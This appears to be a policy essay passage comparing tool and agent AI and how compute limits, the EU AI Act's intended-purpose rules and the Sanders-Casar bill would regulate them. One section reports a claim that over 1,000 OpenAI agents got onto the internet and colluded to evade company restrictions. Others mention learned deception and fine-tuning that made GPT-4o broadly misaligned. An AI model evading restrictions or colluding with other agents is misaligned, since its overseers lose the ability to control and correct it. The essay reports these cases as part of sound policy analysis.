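Gwern's technical argument is that agents will also be better at answering questions. The essay's short proof is that an agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever a tool does, and the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern adds the assumptions that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting is pointless and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. The proof also leaves out the costs of training and supervising the agent.

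Most of the essay is about the choices that a system can make for itself:

| What the system chooses | Example | Direct effect outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of an input to concentrate on | Looking back at one word while translating a sentence | None |
| How long to compute | Spending more steps on a hard question | None |
| Which stored examples to train on | Practising on difficult images | None |
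| Its own design | Trying out different network structures | None |
| Which new data to collect | Running an experiment or searching the internet | Yes |

A program that chooses which data to collect can need far fewer tests than one that collects data at random. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose at which a substance becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing doses at random takes on the order of 1,000 tests. A program that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs 10, because each result halves the range and 2^10 = 1,024. In general, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to log₂(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error as a fraction of the range.

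The first four kinds of choice don't make a system an agent in the sense that worries critics of AI. The chess network that learned by imitation is a transformer, so it concentrates on some parts of its input more than others, but it can only output a move. Even the dose-finding program can remain a tool if it recommends each dose and a technician runs the test, much as Karnofsky proposed for tools that need more data. The laboratory still saves 990 tests, but the program has to wait for the technician 10 times, so the technical argument largely becomes the economic one again.

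Gwern's best example of learning by acting is AlphaGo. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to a professional level, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. It acted only on a simulated board. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit of agency inside a closed simulation if they have an accurate one, as they do for Go but not for medicine or running a company.

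Gwern also argues that a system trained only on records of routine use will have large gaps, because experts avoid disastrous situations, which are therefore missing from the records. The failures of the X-ray classifiers and the CoinRun network are consistent with this, since both failed when a regular feature of their training data changed. Gwern expects reinforcement learning or competition to expose such gaps quickly, but KataGo learned by reinforcement learning, and people used it for about three years before researchers discovered that it misjudged rings of stones.

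### From chatbots to agents

Events since then have mostly supported Gwern's economic prediction. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, an online forum discussion 11 years after Karnofsky's 2012 critique, one reader credited Karnofsky with anticipating chatbots, which answer questions and leave the action to the user. The same reader thought Gwern was winning, because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. General models now write and run software, operate web browsers and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

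Oversight has sometimes failed to keep up, as Gwern expected. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in September 2026, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI reportedly took nearly two weeks to discover this. The account comes from politicians arguing for a ban, but it shows how hard it would be for people to approve each action of so many agents.

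The prediction about how such systems would learn has held up less well. Today's agents get most of their knowledge from predicting text, which is how one would train a tool, and reinforcement learning comes later. Gwern partly allows for this in the essay, calling reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Gwern also admits to having treated the danger of planning inside a tool as mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, turned out to be able to imitate agents.

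So prediction accounts for much of what these systems do, but this is only partly reassuring. One participant in the forum discussion argued that language models had turned out to have common sense. A robot controlled by such a model would probably not flood the room when told to fill a cauldron, though earlier writers had treated this as a very hard problem. Another replied that a program with an explicit objective is in some ways easier to predict than ChatGPT, which may have picked up deceptive behaviour from its training text. Both points seem right. Broad prediction gives a model the knowledge it needs to understand an instruction properly, but under the knowledge premise, a safe system lacks that knowledge.

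### Specialised tools that survive

Drexler expected narrow tools to win in the market despite the advantages of agency, and in some fields they have. Dedicated systems still play chess and predict protein shapes far better than general models do, so people who want the best results at either task have no reason to use a chatbot.

In translation, by contrast, a general model adapted to the task beat the dedicated system in 2026 tests by Martin and colleagues. A company that sells translation might reasonably choose the adapted model and still call its product specialised. The market for specialised products can therefore grow while the number of narrow systems shrinks. This is probably most common where the input and output are text, because a general model already has much of the skill and the company pays only for the adaptation.

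The two comparisons also suggest that competition is least likely to make a tool general when broader knowledge would not improve its performance. Knowledge about people does not help a chess engine play better, so a rival cannot beat it by adding that knowledge. A translation tool, however, can improve with knowledge of what a contract is or why a joke is funny. Competition may still make chess engines more autonomous, but there is no obvious reason for it to make them more general.

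### Narrow tools joined together

A company can also build a broad system by connecting narrow ones, without training anything new. Suppose a taxi firm has separate programs for predicting where people will want a car, setting fares, planning routes and driving. At first, employees read each program's output and decide what to do. To save time, the firm then feeds the predictions into the pricing program, and the fares and bookings into the route planner. After a few more connections, the programs together run a transport business, though each still does its original job.

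The combined system's abilities depend largely on who chooses the order of the steps. If the firm fixes the order, testers can follow a booking from one program to the next. If a general model decides which program to call, 10 programs allow 10^3 = 1,000 sequences of three calls, and the model can also decide what to pass from one program to the next. The knowledge premise then fails for the whole system because it fails for the general model, even if all 10 programs are narrow.

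Gwern describes a more ambitious combination. Customers of a large technology company would upload examples of any task, along with a measure of how serious different mistakes are. A top-level network would then design and train a separate network for each customer, applying what it learned from one job to the next. Each customer would receive a narrow system, but the service producing these systems could take on almost any task that customers had examples of.

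People can also act as the connections. Gwern points out that drivers who follow Google Maps change the traffic it predicts. Braess's paradox, a textbook example, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town every morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes *n*/100 minutes when *n* cars use it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 45 + 20 = 65 minutes. A navigation program then finds a side street that connects the two narrow roads in almost no time. Each driver can save time by using it, so all of them do, and the trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can do better by going back, since either old route would take 85.

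The program in this example is a tool by Karnofsky's definition. But almost nobody second-guesses a route, so leaving the decision to the driver does little to limit the program's effect on the town.

### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed attempt to regulate AI by its use. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use, including the context and conditions, that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market. Systems intended for certain purposes, such as recruitment or deciding who gets credit, count as high-risk and must meet stricter requirements.

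Under the law, the shop from the earlier examples is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a system. If it starts using its customer-service assistant to rank job applicants, it changes the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one and legally becomes the provider. It then takes on the provider's duties, including risk management, documentation and arrangements for human oversight. The original provider has to supply the information the shop needs, unless it had clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. All of this applies even if the shop changed only the written instructions, not the model.

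The rule handles deliberate repurposing well, but it covers less than the report's notion of scope. If the shop has its assistant write recipes, the purpose has changed, but the shop does not become a provider because the new use isn't high-risk. The rule also barely addresses unintended methods. The pricing programs that settled on high prices were still setting prices, the purpose their documentation would have described.

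General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so the Act has separate rules for them. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give a rough test for identifying these models. A model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The guidelines make an exception for models that pass this test but can do only a narrow range of tasks, such as transcribing speech. A chess network would fall outside the category however much computation its training took, because it doesn't generate language, images or video.

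Under the guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with 6,000 examples, which takes far less computation than that. A company could therefore change a model's behaviour on almost every subject without becoming the provider of a new general-purpose model, though the Act's rules on how people use the resulting system would still apply.

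In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. The proposal did not change the definition of intended purpose.

### A limit on computing power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under an earlier name, proposes limiting AI training by the amount of computation used, almost regardless of purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods,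 locate existing AI chips and track new ones.

For most language models, a common estimate of the number of operations is

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, which would require approval. Training one with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24, which the treaty would forbid.

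Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Training the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took roughly four and five times the permitted computation. The treaty also restricts research, because better methods let the same computation produce a more capable model each year. The draft would let people keep using today's AI, but Scher and colleagues accept that the world would forgo some benefits. They also say that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

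The main advantage of computing power as a legal test is that inspectors can check it without understanding the model. Large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies make. But computing power is a poor measure of a system's breadth. A self-driving system might need to train on an enormous amount of video to learn one job, so the draft allows exemptions for applications such as self-driving cars. Someone must then decide whether a proposed system is really for driving, which means the rule still depends on purpose.

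Small systems can be dangerous too. Maiwald and colleagues restored a protein model's ability to predict mutations in viruses by training its 3 billion weights on 1.4 billion tokens. By the usual estimate, that takes 2.5 × 10^19 operations, about a 400th of the amount at which monitoring would begin. This is only a limited objection to the treaty, because Scher and colleagues expect that humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI tools, and they mainly aim to prevent systems that "don't remain passive tools" and could permanently disempower people. A more serious gap for that aim is that the thresholds apply to each training run, so they don't count the combined computation behind several models that a company later connects.

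### The Sanders-Casar bill

A third approach is to regulate what a system can do. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in the United States. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. It also covered systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

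The bill they introduced three weeks later appears to use a stricter test. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system now has to beat human performance in *most* domains or tasks. This could greatly change which systems qualify. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a model beats people at 40, equals them at 20 and does worse at 40. It matches or exceeds human performance on 60 tasks, arguably a broad range, but exceeds it on only 40, which is not most.

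Neither version restricts the most specialised systems, since a chess engine is superhuman in just one domain. But both depend on how people count tasks. Translation could be one task, or a separate task for every pair of languages. A company that connected enough narrow tools might also unintentionally build a single system that beats people in most domains.

The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set rules. This threshold is 10 times the limit in MIRI's draft. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI and that he hoped the technology would lead to medical breakthroughs.

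A separate provision bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the bill defines as those that could lead to superintelligence. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify their own functions. Del Schlangen objected in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that this would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors had said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. Schlangen also pointed out that the criminal penalties, of up to 20 years in prison, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

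The list may also cover narrow systems, because a single trait is enough. Read literally, it could include a poker program, which deceives human opponents whenever it bluffs, or the automated tools that security teams use to break into their own systems. Courts or the new department might well read it more sensibly and ask whether the trait could lead to superintelligence, which a poker program's bluffing plainly could not. But the developer would have to rely on them to read it that way.

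Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected to the first version of the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but he called a permanent ban by one country too broad and said it would leave the United States behind. He also thought the bill's drafters were naive about how hard it is to measure AI against human performance. The bill has supporters inside AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives it little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress.

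### What each kind of rule gets wrong

If the aim is to leave controllable narrow tools alone and restrict systems that could escape control, each kind of rule makes different mistakes.

| Rule based on | May miss | May restrict unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Smaller models that somebody connects or improves | A huge model that only drives cars |
| Purpose | A general model with a harmless official job | A simple program for sorting job applications |
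| Capability | Abilities that testers fail to find | A poker program that bluffs |

Some of these are mistakes only by this standard. The AI Act regulates recruitment software because it can produce unfair decisions about applicants, and a simple program can do that even while its operator fully controls it.

The rules also take effect at different times. An inspector can estimate computing power before training starts. A provider states a system's purpose before selling it, but customers may change the purpose later. Testers can measure a capability only once the system exists, so a developer might build a model before learning that a ban on capabilities makes it illegal. Courts would then have to decide how much the developer should have foreseen, which makes Schlangen's point about recklessness more important.

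Lawmakers can combine the tests, as the Commission does when it starts with computing power and then exempts models that do only one job. Marcus recommends wording by Aguirre that goes further. Under it, developers could continue to build "narrowly-scoped AI tools" and systems well below the leading models in programming, cybersecurity and autonomy. Developers would have to convince an independent authority that they could control systems combining more intelligence, generality and autonomy before building them.

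That wording would protect a chess engine or a protein predictor, but it leaves unclear whether one of the most capable general models would count as narrowly scoped if a company fine-tuned it to read medical scans and sold it only to hospitals. If it did count, anyone who obtained the weights could use the model's other abilities.
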